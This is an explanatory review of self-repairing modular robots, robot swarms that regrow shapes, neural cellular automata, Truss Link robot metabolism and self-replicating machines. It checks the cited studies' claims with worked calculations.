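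Connectors can fail as well. It takes at least 99 connections to hold 100 modules together. If each has a 0.005 probability of failing and the robot cannot repair it, all of them survive 61 per cent of the time, which cuts the 92 per cent to 56. Real designs can include redundant connections, but these add weight.

The assumption that modules fail independently is probably the least realistic. A fall may break several neighbouring modules at once, and identical modules usually run identical software, so one programming error could disable all of them, including the spares. If the chance of a failure that disables every module is 5 per cent, adding spares cannot raise the robot's reliability above 95 per cent.

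### A robot that reassembles after a kick

In *Towards Robotic Self-reassembly After Explosion* (2007), Yim, Shirmohammadi and colleagues addressed a different kind of failure, in which the modules survive but the body comes apart. They built a two-legged walker from 15 CKbot modules in three clusters, each with four jointed modules and one camera module. Screws held each cluster together, but only magnets joined the clusters, so a hard knock would separate the robot at the magnets and spare the more fragile parts. The researchers compare this to a ski binding that releases the boot before the leg breaks.

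A person kicked the walker in the midsection, and it broke into three clusters. The clusters regularly exchange infrared messages through their connecting faces, so they detected the separation when replies stopped arriving. Each cluster sensed the direction of gravity and turned itself upright. It then rotated on the spot and looked for the other clusters' lights, each of which blinked in its own pattern. Two clusters found each other and docked, helped by magnets that pulled their faces together once they were within about a centimetre. The pair then moved as one body to find the third cluster. When all three had joined, the robot stood up and walked on.

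Yim and colleagues divide self-repair into diagnosis, planning and execution, and the demonstration included all three without a person moving the pieces. But much of the planning had been done beforehand. The program followed a fixed sequence of states, and the researchers had created the gaits by posing the robot by hand and recording its joint angles. They also didn't address broken motors or electronics, so the robot could restore its arrangement after a kick, but a person would still have had to repair a burned-out motor inside a cluster.

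### Replacing the unit in charge

Central control makes a modular robot easier to coordinate, but the controlling unit becomes a weak point. *Mergeable nervous systems for robots* (Mathews, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) describes modular robots that are centrally controlled but can survive the loss of the controller. The robots are round, measure 17 centimetres across, and drive on tracks and wheels. One robot attaches to another by inserting three fingers into a ring around the other's body and spreading them.

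The joined robots form a tree. The unit at its root, called the brain unit, makes the decisions for the whole body, and each unit below it keeps a description of itself and everything attached beneath it. When two bodies join, the brain unit of the one that attached gives up control. A message describing the attached body's shape passes up the tree to the other brain unit, and each unit on the way adds its own position. The new body doesn't need test movements like those Bongard's robot made, because each unit starts with a template of its own hardware and has information about the angle at which its neighbours are attached.

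The same descriptions make it possible to replace the brain unit. The brain unit regularly sends out a signal called a heartbeat, which every unit acknowledges and passes down. If a unit stops receiving heartbeats from the unit above, it treats that unit as failed. It can then immediately take control of everything below it, since it already has the description it needs.

To test this, Mathews and colleagues had eight units assemble into a Y shape and then injected a fault into the brain unit. The three units attached to it detected the fault, let go and became the brain units of three separate robots. These robots then merged into one, as close to the original shape as possible. In a second test, the fault was in another part of the body. The robot shed the part that contained the faulty unit and recruited two new units to restore the original shape.

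The connector may explain why one fault removed two units. Each unit has a single gripper, which it uses to hold the unit above it in the tree. When the brain unit fails, the units below can let go. But when a unit lower down fails, its gripper is still inside its parent, and the parent cannot push it out. The parent can only release its own grip on the next unit up and leave with the failed unit attached.

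Central control also delays reactions, because a signal takes 100 milliseconds to pass between neighbouring units and has to reach the brain unit and come back. The ten-unit robot could therefore take up to a second to react, and a line of 1,000 units could take 200 seconds. Compact bodies would react faster, though perhaps not as fast as Mathews and colleagues estimate. They assume that the longest path grows with the logarithm of the number of units, which would allow 1,000 units to react in about two seconds. But 1,000 round units on a flat floor would form 18 rings around the brain unit, so they would take about 3.6 seconds.

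The self-healing tests used artificial faults, and the researchers wrote the rules for rebuilding this shape. The heartbeat detects only complete failures, so each unit has to detect its own partial failures. Still, of the physical demonstrations here, this one comes closest to carrying out the whole procedure, from detecting a fault to bringing in spares and giving the new body a working controller.

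### Legged metamachines

These robots all move slowly or on flat floors. In March 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published work from Northwestern University on legged metamachines, modular robots that run and jump outdoors. The university's press release, *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), describes each module as half a metre long, with two sticks joined by a central sphere. The sphere holds a battery, a circuit board and a motor that turns one joint. A single module can roll, turn and jump.

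*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical account. Each module has 18 places where another can attach, in any of three orientations. Two modules can join in 435 distinct ways, and five in roughly 10¹¹, too many to test one by one.

According to the paper, the researchers found the designs by Bayesian optimization. They generated 500,000 random bodies and trained a neural network to compress the description of a body into eight numbers. A search program then chose promising sets of eight numbers with a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that Cully's robot used to choose gaits. For each set, the program reconstructed the body, let it learn to walk in simulation and used its score to improve the next choice. The search found better bodies with the compression than without it. The press release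 describes a different method, an evolutionary algorithm that mutated and bred designs and discarded the weak ones, but the paper's method involves no breeding.

The team built three of the resulting designs, with three, four and five modules. The robots crossed sand, mud, grass, gravel, tree roots and uneven bricks without further training. When the researchers flipped them over with a wooden plank, a second controller took over and turned them upright.

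For the damage tests, the researchers used a four-legged robot they had designed by hand rather than one produced by the search. It had five modules, one for the torso and one for each leg. The compressed space could not represent this body properly, and the network returned it with a longer spine and only one hind leg. The damage results are therefore evidence about the modules and their controller, and do not show that the computer-designed bodies are especially hard to disable.

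To prepare the controller for damage, the team trained separate controllers in simulation for the intact robot and for bodies missing one, two or four legs. They then trained a single network to imitate all of them. This network uses the modules' last three seconds of movement to choose the next action, so it can respond to a lost leg without diagnosing the damage or searching for a new gait.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. The researchers tested 12 patterns of leg loss, six of which had been used to train the network. For each pattern, they cut the legs at ten random sets of places and ran each damaged body five times, for 600 runs in total. The network nearly always moved the robot faster than the original walking controller did. It was also faster in most tests where one or two motors went dead but stayed attached, a kind of damage not included in its training. However, the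 original controller had not been trained with missing legs, so it was not a demanding comparison.

The team tried only three amputations on the physical robot. It kept moving, which confirms that the controller can work outside the simulator, but three cases are too few to show how often it would fail. Most legged robots could not continue after losing several legs, but even a single remaining module of this robot can roll away.

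This is compensation. Yu and colleagues join the modules with bolts, which suit a robot that lands hard after a jump but prevent it from attaching a new leg by itself. Northwestern University's claim that a severed leg can "roll home and rejoin its team" is only partly supported. The leg can roll, but its controller uses only motion and joint sensors, which cannot detect where the rest of the robot is, and someone would have to bolt the leg back on if it returned.

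The modules were also less independent in the tests than the release suggests. Each has enough computing power to control itself, but for convenience the researchers ran the controller on a separate computer, which received sensor readings and sent back commands over Wi-Fi. The modules did not communicate directly with one another. If the Wi-Fi connection had failed, a robot would have lost its controller even if its legs were undamaged.

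## Restoring the shape of a robot swarm

The legged metamachines took their commands from one computer, whereas a swarm usually has no central controller. It is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by exchanging messages with their neighbours. If some break, others may be able to move into the gap, so the group can recover its shape even though no robot can repair itself. This is difficult because each robot has to use messages that travel only a few centimetres to work out whether it is in the right place.

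### A picture in every robot

In 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal of Harvard University had 1,024 robots arrange themselves on a table into shapes such as a starfish. The robots, called Kilobots, are about three centimetres across. Two vibrating motors make a Kilobot slide forwards or turn, though not very precisely. It communicates with robots within ten centimetres by bouncing infrared light off the table. The receiver can use the signal's strength to estimate how far away the sender is, but not in which direction.

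Every robot carries the same program and the same picture of the target shape. A person places four specially programmed seed robots beside the packed group to mark where the shape should begin. Robots at the edge of the group then set off a few at a time and follow the group's outline until they reach the seeds.

On the way, each robot calculates its position from its distances to robots that have already settled. Suppose three settled robots have the coordinates (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), and a new robot measures distances of 5, 3 and 4 from them. Only the point (4, 3) fits. The first two distances alone would also fit (4, −3), so the robot needs three reference points that do not lie on a line. It compares its calculated position with the picture. Once inside the shape, it keeps following the edge until it is about to leave the shape again or meets a settled robot in the same layer. It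 then stops for good and becomes a reference point for later arrivals.

### Counting hops

A robot's layer is the smallest number of times a message must pass from robot to robot to reach it from the seed. The seed sends out a zero, and every other robot takes the lowest number it receives and adds one. In this invented example, 20 robots stand on a grid and exchange messages only with the robots directly beside, above and below them. The seed is at the bottom left, and someone then removes three robots from the middle column.

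| Row | Counts before | Counts after |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 4 5 6 7 | 3 4 5 6 7 |
| Second | 2 3 4 5 6 | 2 3 – 7 8 |
| Third | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 – 8 9 |
| Bottom | 0 1 2 3 4 | 0 1 – 9 10 |

The robot at the bottom right has not moved, but its count rises from 4 to 10 because messages now have to go up and over the gap. Robots in the packed group use these counts to find the outer edge, where a robot has no neighbour with a higher count than its own. The removal therefore changes which robot would leave first, from the one at the top right to the one at the bottom right.

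The counts take a while to settle. In the bottom row, the robot just right of the gap had a count of 3 because its missing neighbour had 2. Its two remaining neighbours both have 4, so it changes to 5, even though those 4s were based on its old count of 3. If all the robots update together, the right-hand side needs six rounds of messages to reach the correct values.

If the seed fails, the lowest count keeps rising for as long as the robots exchange messages, because each robot's new count is at least one more than the lowest count in the previous round. A programmer could treat any count larger than the number of robots as a sign that the seed is gone, but the swarm would then need a way to choose a new seed. The Kilobots depend on a person to provide their starting point, which Tomita's hexagonal units choose for themselves. Losing the seed affects the Kilobots' coordinates less than their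 counts, because settled robots already have coordinates and can pass them on.

### Traffic jams and warped shapes

The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours. The team also ran 11 experiments with smaller groups, and had about 100 robots form the same rectangle ten times. Although the robots are imprecise, they completed the shape in every run without anyone recharging or reprogramming them.

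Congestion is one reason it took so long. The robots follow one another around the edge, so a slow one holds up everything behind it. The program lets only a random few start at once, but a robot with a dead motor could still block the route permanently. A Kilobot has no sensor that would detect a dead motor, but it can track its distances to its neighbours. If these stay the same when it should be moving, it restarts its motors or signals the others to go around it.

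The shapes also came out somewhat warped. The researchers measured this with a camera, comparing each robot's true position with the one it had calculated. A robot calculates its position from neighbours whose positions are already slightly wrong, so the errors build up. In a line of 30 robots that each add an error of two millimetres, random errors would partly cancel, and the typical error at the far end would be 2 × √30, or about 11 millimetres, a third of a robot's width. If every robot overestimated by two millimetres, the error would be 60 millimetres, nearly two robot widths. It helps that the picture specifies only the outline, because the robots inside it can pack together in many different ways.

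None of these experiments tested regrowth, and the team left recovery from large-scale damage to future work. The current method seems poorly suited to such recovery because settled robots stay where they are. If someone removed an arm from a finished starfish, the robots in the other arms would not move to replace it. Only robots still on their way to the shape could fill the gap.

The Kilobots in the finished starfish stand side by side without attaching to one another, so Divband Soorati et al. (2019) describe them as essentially emulating self-assembly, unlike swarm robots that do attach. In National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, Rubenstein explains that a docking mechanism tends to determine the design of the rest of the robot. He also hopes for robots that could form a bridge when they reach water, as fire ants do, without being given a picture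 of one.

### Arms without a picture

Slavkov, Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues (2018), in *Morphogenesis in Robot Swarms*, used Kilobots with neither a picture nor coordinates. Instead, each robot keeps track of the amounts of two imaginary chemicals, U and V, and sends these numbers to its neighbours. With the team's settings, and leaving out the limits on how fast each chemical can form, the amounts *u* and *v* change at the rates

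∂*u*/∂*t* = 160(0.05*u* − 0.08*v* + 0.03) + 0.5∇²*u*,

∂*v*/∂*t* = 160(0.1*u* − 0.06*v* − 0.12) + 10∇²*v*.

The brackets describe how the chemicals react inside one robot. U promotes the production of both chemicals, and V suppresses U. The terms with ∇² describe spreading, which a robot calculates by adding up the differences between its neighbours' amounts and its own.

If every robot had *u* = 2.28 and *v* = 1.8, both brackets would be zero and nothing would change. If one robot has slightly more U than the rest, U starts to increase there, and so does V. If V stayed in place, it would bring U back down. But V spreads 20 times as readily as U, so much of it passes to the surrounding robots and suppresses U there instead. The swarm ends up with fairly evenly spaced spots of high U. Alan Turing described this kind of mechanism in 1952 as a way for an embryo to form patterns.

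The robots wait about ten minutes for the pattern to form before any of them moves. A robot then sets off if it has little U and is at the edge of the swarm. It counts as an edge robot if its number of neighbours, divided by the average number its neighbours have, is below 0.8. For example, a robot with five neighbours, which themselves average eight, has a ratio of 0.63 and so is at the edge. A moving robot follows the edge until it comes close to a robot with high U, then stops. Robots pile up around the spots of high U, and the piles grow into arms. As an arm gets longer, its spot stays at the tip, although different robots now form the tip.

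The team started nine runs with about 300 robots in a disc, and five of the runs produced a regular shape with four arms. A run took about three hours, or three and a half on average according to CWI, the Dutch research institute where one of the team worked. A swarm of 110 robots grew three arms instead of four smaller ones, because the reaction fixes the distance between spots. In three other runs, the researchers switched off the reaction and gave the robots random, fixed amounts of U. No arms grew, so the movement rules alone did not produce them.

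Without a target form there is no shape error to report. Slavkov and colleagues used a shape index instead, the perimeter divided by 2√(π × area). It is 1 for a disc, and for a cross made of five equal squares it is

12 / (2√(5π)) = 1.51.

The index measures how much the swarm's shape differs from a disc, so a swarm with arms in odd places could score as well as a neat cross.

When the researchers removed the robots from one arm but left part of its spot behind, the arm grew back with a small dent. When they removed two arms together with their spots, the two remaining arms grew instead, and the lost ones did not return. When they cut a swarm in half and left the halves close together, the halves merged again. There were only a few such tests. Slavkov and colleagues call the shapes robust to damage, which is fair if it means that the swarm still has arms afterwards, though they may not be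 the same arms. The robots in a new arm come from elsewhere in the swarm, so the swarm is smaller each time robots are removed.

The swarm's four neat arms were temporary. In longer runs, the robots drifted into irregular shapes with tentacles, so someone who wanted a cross would have to stop them at the right moment.

### One trained rule for every cell

Local rules that produce a particular shape are hard to write by hand. In *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) used training to find such rules. They worked with a neural cellular automaton, a grid of simulated cells in which a small neural network repeatedly updates each cell's state according to the states of its neighbours.

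A cell's state consists of 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one indicates whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning, so the network can use them as signals between cells. For each number, the network receives the cell's own value and estimates of how that value changes horizontally and vertically across the surrounding three-by-three block. It uses these 48 inputs to compute a small change to each of the 16 numbers. Every cell runs the same network, which has about 8,000 adjustable parameters. Only a random half of the cells update at each step, so the method does not depend on a shared clock.

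Training starts from a single live cell. The program runs the network for some number of steps, compares the result with a target picture, such as a lizard, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The trained networks could grow a lizard, but when they ran for longer than in training, some patterns died out and others never stopped growing, because training had not covered what happened after the comparison.

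To correct this, the team kept a pool of 1,024 patterns from earlier rounds and began most training runs from these instead of from a single cell. The network now had to maintain a finished lizard as well as grow one. The researchers then erased half of a finished pattern, or a square from its centre. The lizard regrew well, although nobody had trained the network to regrow it, but networks trained the same way on other pictures responded quite differently. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Mordvintsev's virtual butterflies also regenerated, although he had not planned it.

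To improve regrowth, the team damaged patterns during training. Before each round, the program drew eight patterns from the pool and erased a random circle from each of the three best. Networks trained this way recovered much more reliably, even from rectangular cuts, which were not part of the training.

A trained rule therefore combines the main advantages of the two Kilobot methods. A designer can choose the shape, as with the stored picture, and the shape can grow back after a cut, as some of the arms did. However, the rule runs on a grid, where the lizard's missing leg reappears because empty positions next to live cells can become live. A swarm would have to bring a robot to each of those positions.

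### Regrowing a simulated body

*Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata* (Horibe, Walker and Risi, 2021) applied the method to simulated soft robots that can walk. The cells are small cubes of muscle or passive material on a 9 × 9 × 9 grid. An evolutionary search found networks that could grow a walking body from one cell in ten steps. The researchers then removed one side from each of three bodies. The networks that had grown these bodies could not restore them, so the researchers evolved a second network for each robot, solely to regrow the missing side.

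| Robot | Cells matching the original after regrowth | Distance walked when damaged | Distance walked after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biped | 86% or 95% | 67% | 90% |
| Tripod | 99.9% | 4% | 45% |
| Multiped | 91% | 12% | 27% |

The distances are percentages of how far the intact robot walked in the same time. The paper gives the biped's match as both 86 per cent and 696 of 729 cells (95 per cent), so one figure must be a mistake. The lower figure fits better with the paper's comment that the biped was the hardest to reproduce.

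All of the match scores are inflated because the outermost layer of the grid, which makes up 386 of the 729 cells, is always empty. A network that regrew nothing would still score at least 53 per cent.

Walking is a more useful test than shape, and the two often don't recover equally. The tripod recovered every cell but one and still walked less than half as far as before, apparently because the missing cell had kept it from spinning. The biped matched its old shape less closely but walked almost normally. However, the damage had also reduced its walking the least, since its remaining half could walk fairly well alone. Matching the old shape cell by cell is therefore a poor training goal for a robot that has to move, unless the training gives extra weight to the cells that matter for walking.

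The researchers also switched to the second network themselves after causing the damage, and they had evolved it for that particular cut. In a follow-up study, *Severe Damage Recovery in Evolving Soft Robots through Differentiable Programming* (2022), Horibe, Walker and colleagues still used evolution to find the bodies but trained the regrowth as Mordvintsev's team had, by gradually adjusting the network to reduce its errors. They report that robots regained more than 80 per cent of their function after severe damage, again only in simulation.

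### Bricks that classify their own shape

Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that each cell could be a tiny physical computer, with about ten kilobytes of memory for its program. Moreno, Faina and colleagues built something close to this in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025). Their bricks are cubes made of circuit boards, each with a microcontroller, a coloured light and a connector on every face. People plug the bricks together into an object, and the bricks then identify what kind of object they form. *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020) had earlier done something similar with simulated cells in two dimensions, which had to agree on which handwritten digit they formed.

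Every brick runs the same network and receives messages only from the bricks it touches. It chooses one of seven labels, such as table, chair or guitar, and shows its choice with its light. The team built a plane, a boat, a guitar of 26 bricks and a round table of 197. In three tests of each object, every brick reached the right label. This took about 23 updates, or 70 seconds, because the bricks exchange messages for three seconds before each update. Some of the delay is unavoidable because information moves only one brick per update.

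In simulation, the network was right 98.97 per cent of the time on the 487 shapes used to train it. The tests on altered shapes are more informative, though there were only four. The bricks correctly labelled a table with five short legs in random places, a boat with its bridge moved and a smaller plane, but classified a smaller table as a chair.

The team also silenced 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the bricks at random. Even at 15 per cent, this only slightly affected the plane and the boat. The guitar was much more vulnerable, because one silent brick in its narrow neck can block messages between the two ends.

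Damage detection is harder than classification, because a table with a piece missing may look like an intact chair. Moreno and colleagues therefore trained a different version of the network, which receives a compressed description of the object's exact intended shape. Each cell reports either that its neighbourhood is complete or that something is missing in one of six directions. These reports were more than 90 per cent accurate.

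A program can use the reports to rebuild an object by adding a cell wherever the existing cells report a gap, until they report none. Starting from only a few cells, a condition not included in training, the largest network rebuilt boats with an accuracy of 0.95, tables with 0.92, guitars with 0.67 and houses with 0.64. The low score for houses may be because the training set contained only six of them. A shortage of examples is less likely to explain the low score for guitars, since the training set contained 68.

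The damage and rebuilding results come from simulated shapes, while the tests with physical bricks covered classification and silenced bricks. The bricks have no motors and run on external power. A damaged table made of them could at most show where a brick was missing, and a person would have to plug in the new one. Moreno and colleagues write that active self-repair will require bricks that can move, and suggest that later versions might take replacements from a pool of spares.

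## Taking in parts from other machines and making new ones

Moreno's bricks can signal that a neighbour is missing, but a person has to plug in the new one. Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University built modules that can move, so a robot made of them can collect a spare and attach it. Under their two criteria for robot metabolism, a robot can get active physical help only from robots made of the same components, and it can take in only energy, other robots and robot parts. This allows it to take in finished modules, whereas a cell has to build its own parts from the sugar it takes in.

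### The Truss Link

The module, called a Truss Link, is a bar 28 centimetres long that weighs 280 grams. Two motors can extend it to 43 centimetres by pushing its ends outwards. Each end holds a magnetic ball that turns freely to align its poles with those of any nearby magnet, so links can join at a wide range of angles. A link detaches by contracting fully, which pulls the magnets back inside their shells.

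A single link can only crawl forwards or backwards, by lengthening and shortening, but three links joined in a triangle can also steer. Six links can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, which can shift its weight until it topples onto another face. Toppling requires links that can stretch by more than 41.5 per cent of their shortest length, and these links can stretch by 53 per cent.

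The links measure their own extension and battery voltage, but they have no sensors for finding one another. A laptop does most of the computing and sends commands over Wi-Fi. An operator controlled every physical experiment, holding down number keys to select links and arrow keys to lengthen or shorten them. Other keys started ready-made movements, such as crawling as a tetrahedron. According to the supplement by Wyder and colleagues, these movements work only if each link is in the position the program was written for, so the operator had to assemble each shape in the right order.

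### From single links to a walking tetrahedron

The main experiment took place on a carpeted course about four metres long, with adjustable slopes. Six separate links started at one end. Three joined into a triangle and the other three into a three-pointed star. The triangle and star then connected to make a diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an upright cylinder and folded until its tail met its tip, forming a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick. Wyder and colleagues call this shape a ratchet tetrahedron.

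The robot gained new abilities as it grew. The triangle crawled around an obstacle that had stopped a single link. The diamond pushed itself over a 25-millimetre step that the triangle could not cross, and the tetrahedron toppled onto a metal bar that the diamond could not climb. Speed did not increase as steadily. The team measured it in body lengths per crawling cycle on a ten-degree downward slope. The last column gives the team's averages converted to centimetres per minute.

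| Shape | Body lengths per cycle | Seconds per cycle | Centimetres per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 0.2070 | 36 | 9.7 |
| Triangle | 0.0573 | 36 | 2.3 |
| Tetrahedron | 0.2674 | 36 | 10.9 |
| Ratchet tetrahedron | 0.1979 | 16 | 18.2 |

A link that joins a triangle therefore ends up moving at about a quarter of its former speed. The paper emphasizes the last step, in which the seventh link makes the tetrahedron over 66.5 per cent faster. That figure comes from dividing the distance per cycle by the time per cycle:

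(0.1979 / 16) / (0.2674 / 36) = 1.665.

All of the gain comes from the shorter cycle. The ratchet tetrahedron covers 26 per cent less ground per cycle than the plain one, so it would be slower if both took 36 seconds per cycle. The extra link may well be what shortens the cycle, because a motor takes 15 to 20 seconds to extend fully and the walking stick probably lets the robot use shorter strokes. But the team tuned each gait by hand, and the measurements do not show how fast a plain tetrahedron could go with a better gait.

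The ratchet tetrahedron is also much less consistent. The standard deviation of its distance per cycle is 0.1494, three quarters of the average, compared with 0.0063 for the plain tetrahedron. It tends to turn away from the slope and move sideways. The team left out stretches of video in which a robot got stuck, so the table covers only successful crawling.

### What the operator and the course contributed

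Folding the diamond into a tetrahedron was the hardest step, because its tail is attached at only one end and swings freely. Over 37 attempts, the researchers changed the distance and tilt of the cylinder and flattened the carpet, while the operator learned to control the robot. The robot first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last change to the course.

Wyder and colleagues compare the course to an egg or a womb, which also provides the conditions needed for early development. The comparison is reasonable, and the course meets their first criterion because a ledge gives no active help. However, people adjusted the ledge and cylinder until one particular fold worked. A robot growing elsewhere might need a different course, which it could not build.

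To estimate how often the shapes would form without an operator, the team simulated 2,000 runs in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. A diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of the runs. The links began near their starting positions in the physical experiment, which made this result more likely. Most of the diamonds formed in a different way from the one the team had demonstrated, since a triangle and a star existed at the same time in only 9.2 per cent of runs.

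None of the 2,000 runs produced a tetrahedron. This does not mean that the probability is zero, but it does limit how high it can be. If a run has a probability *p* of producing a tetrahedron, the probability that 2,000 runs all fail is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) = 0.0015.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of forming a tetrahedron is therefore about 0.15 per cent per run, or one in 670. Even at that rate, one tetrahedron would take an average of more than nine days of 20-minute runs, with someone resetting the links each time. The true rate could be far lower. Among the 886 runs that produced a diamond, the upper bound on the chance of folding is still only about 0.34 per cent per run, because none of those diamonds folded.

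Wyder and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more simulated runs would eventually have produced a tetrahedron, and that links could therefore grow even if they acted randomly. They base this on the operator having formed one with the physical links. The operator's success shows that some sequence of commands works on the real course, but not that the simulation's random movements, which are smooth waves with random settings, include such a sequence, or that the motors would last long enough to reach it. The simulation also overestimates the pull on each connector when more than two meet, which would probably make it easier for shapes to form and stay together. The claim is well supported for flat shapes, but the simulation provides no positive evidence for the step into three dimensions, which is what makes this robot unusual.

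### Recovering from a fall and dropping a dead link

The magnets between Truss Links separate in an impact before the more delicate parts break, as the magnets in Yim's walker did when it was kicked. The team had robots shaped like triangles, stars and diamonds crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge and then tried to put them back together.

One star lost all its connections when it landed. Its links happened to roll close to each other, and about three minutes later they had formed a star again and crawled away. A diamond broke into a star and a triangle, with the star on top. The star shuffled off the triangle and reconnected with it at one corner, then at a second corner after another four minutes of manoeuvring. One triangle lost a single connection and closed up again.

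Other attempts failed. Some links rolled away down the slope, and one triangle re-formed as a star. The paper shows a successful recovery for each shape but gives no success rate, so we know only that recovery is possible. Yim's clusters had cameras and a program for finding each other, whereas here the operator had to notice which connections had broken and decide how to restore them.

A broken connection leaves every link in working order. To test the replacement of a link, the team used the Truss Links' programmed "death sequence". When a link's battery voltage drops below a threshold, the link contracts fully and releases its magnets. Wyder and colleagues compare this to the programmed death of cells in an animal.

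In the demonstration, the ratchet tetrahedron first attached itself to a spare link on the ground. The team then triggered the death sequence in the tetrahedron's walking stick, which let go and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled twice to get into position, lifted the spare, swung it into its centre and walked on, less than six minutes after the old stick fell off.

The old link still worked, since it had just contracted both of its motors on command. It needed to work to detach itself, because the connectors use permanent magnets, which hold on without power. A link with a low battery can still let go if it contracts before the power runs out, but one with a jammed motor or a burned-out processor would stay attached. Its neighbours could release it only by contracting fully, which would probably collapse the tetrahedron. Mathews's robots had a similar problem with their grippers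 and solved it by discarding a healthy unit along with the faulty one. Shedding a Truss Link also works better on a slope, where the discarded link can roll out of the way, and the tetrahedron needs the slope to pick up the new one.

### One robot lifting another

Once a ratchet tetrahedron exists, it can help make a second tetrahedron without the risky fall from the ledge. The researchers placed it on a raised platform with a slot. A triangle and a star crawled underneath and connected at one point. The ratchet tetrahedron lowered its seventh link through the slot, attached it to that point and lifted. The star's two free links then shuffled towards the triangle's other corners until they connected, and the ratchet tetrahedron let go of the new body.

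The magnets were barely strong enough for this. Six links weigh 1.68 kilograms, so lifting them takes about 16.5 newtons, but two connectors separate at about 13.7 newtons. The ratchet tetrahedron therefore had to rest its link on the edge of the slot. Larger bodies will make the problem worse, because each extra link adds its full weight but the force holding a joint together grows more slowly.

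The team explored different arrangements over 61 trials. After the last change to the setup, three of ten attempts produced a tetrahedron. Common causes of failure were operator errors, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent (a 95 per cent interval). Wyder and colleagues may be right that help from another robot makes a tetrahedron significantly easier to form, but three successes in ten attempts is hard to distinguish from the earlier one in six.

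A seven-link robot helped to assemble a six-link one, which is as close as the Truss Links come to reproduction. The new robot would still have to find a seventh link to become a copy of its helper. Each link came from a workshop and contained more than $200 worth of materials.

### Machines that copy themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s and 1950s. According to Freitas, he wanted to show how such a machine might be logically organized. A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a description of itself, and the copy needs one too. If the description had to include a description of itself, it would never end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the same description twice. One part of the machine follows it as instructions to build a new body, and another part copies it without interpreting it and puts the copy into the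 new body.

Von Neumann proposed two kinds of model. The cellular model is a mathematical grid whose squares change according to fixed rules, like the cells of Mordvintsev's lizard. The kinematic model is a physical machine that collects parts from its surroundings and assembles them. The kinematic model is closer to engineering, but according to Freitas, von Neumann left only a very informal description of it. He also assumed a supply of parts, which a physical machine would have to get from somewhere.

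In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and two colleagues reported in *Nature* a robot made of motorized cubes that assembled a copy of itself from more cubes, which people supplied ready-made. Wyder and colleagues, who include Lipson, describe earlier systems of their own as "capable of self-production", which presumably refers to these cubes. But the robot only arranged the cubes and could not make them, just as a Truss Link tetrahedron cannot make links.

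Freitas and Merkle define a kinematic replicator as a manufacturing system that can make an architecturally identical copy of itself. In their account, a system can fully replicate on its own only if it has closure, meaning that its output equals or exceeds the components and inputs it needs. For parts, one can express closure as the percentage of a machine's own parts that it can make.

Suppose a small factory contains 1,000 parts and can make 950 of them, so its closure is 95 per cent. The other 50 are computer chips. The owners add a chip-making machine, which supplies all 50 but has 200 parts of its own. The enlarged factory can make 120 of these. It now contains 1,200 parts and can make 1,120, so its closure is

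1,120 / 1,200 = 0.933, or 93.3 per cent.

The factory has solved its original problem, but it now needs 80 parts from outside instead of 50. Closure improves only if the new machinery is made mostly of parts the factory can already make. The easiest parts to make, such as frames and brackets, also tend to be the heaviest, so a machine could make most of its own weight and still depend on suppliers for every motor and chip.

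Even just to repair itself, the same invented factory would need to make parts as fast as they wear out. If its 1,200 parts last 600 days on average, about two wear out each day. A factory that could make every kind of part but finished only one a day would still gradually break down.

NSS's *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) applies these questions to a factory on the Moon, where every missing part would presumably have to come from Earth. The study assumes that machines can, in theory, build copies of themselves, and examines how engineers could identify all the functions a real one must carry out. It also suggests that inspection and repair strategies may be vital to a replicating system, which is plausible because a factory that breaks down before finishing a copy leaves no successor. Freitas describes a more gradual approach, in which engineers identify the factory operations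 they can already automate and then look for ways to extend these to total replication. This might be slow because, as the chip example shows, each new operation adds new parts.

By this measure, both the Truss Links and the cubes have a parts closure of zero. They can assemble an entire body from existing modules, which is useful when spares are available, but they cannot make new modules.

### A sensor made from artificial blood

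A moth-shaped robot from the University of Tartu in Estonia and the Italian Institute of Technology comes closer to making a part. *Receptogenesis in a Vascularized Robotic Embodiment* (Pankratov, Zinatullin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a liquid soaks into the robot's plastic body and hardens there into a sensor for ultraviolet light. New Atlas covered the robot in November in *Robot moth grows new sensor using its own blood* (Kardoudi, 2026).

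The researchers 3D-printed the body from PETG, a transparent plastic. Veins about a millimetre wide carry the liquid across the thorax and wings, and narrow gaps between the printed lines spread it further. The liquid is mainly pyrrole, a small molecule that can link into chains, and a chemical that starts the linking when ultraviolet light breaks it down. It soaks roughly ten micrometres into the plastic in about 20 seconds. An ultraviolet lamp then shines on one area for a minute. The pyrrole there forms polypyrrole, a dark polymer that stays embedded in the plastic, and the rest of the body remains clear.

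Leftover pyrrole initially keeps the new polymer in a poorly conducting form. Ultraviolet light frees electric charges in it, so its resistance drops and then recovers over about 300 seconds. Two gold wires under the patch let a small processor measure the change. Resistance ranged from 200 to 2,000 kilohms across patches, so the processor checks for a drop of about one per cent instead of using the absolute value.

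To check that the polymer was responsible, the team tested plastic that had soaked up the liquid but had not yet hardened. It did not respond to a weak ultraviolet lamp, whereas the finished patch did. After five falling readings in a row, the processor switched on a current that heated metal wires between the thorax and the wings, making the wings flap. The researchers grew one patch in a wing and another in the thorax, but only the thorax patch controlled the flapping.

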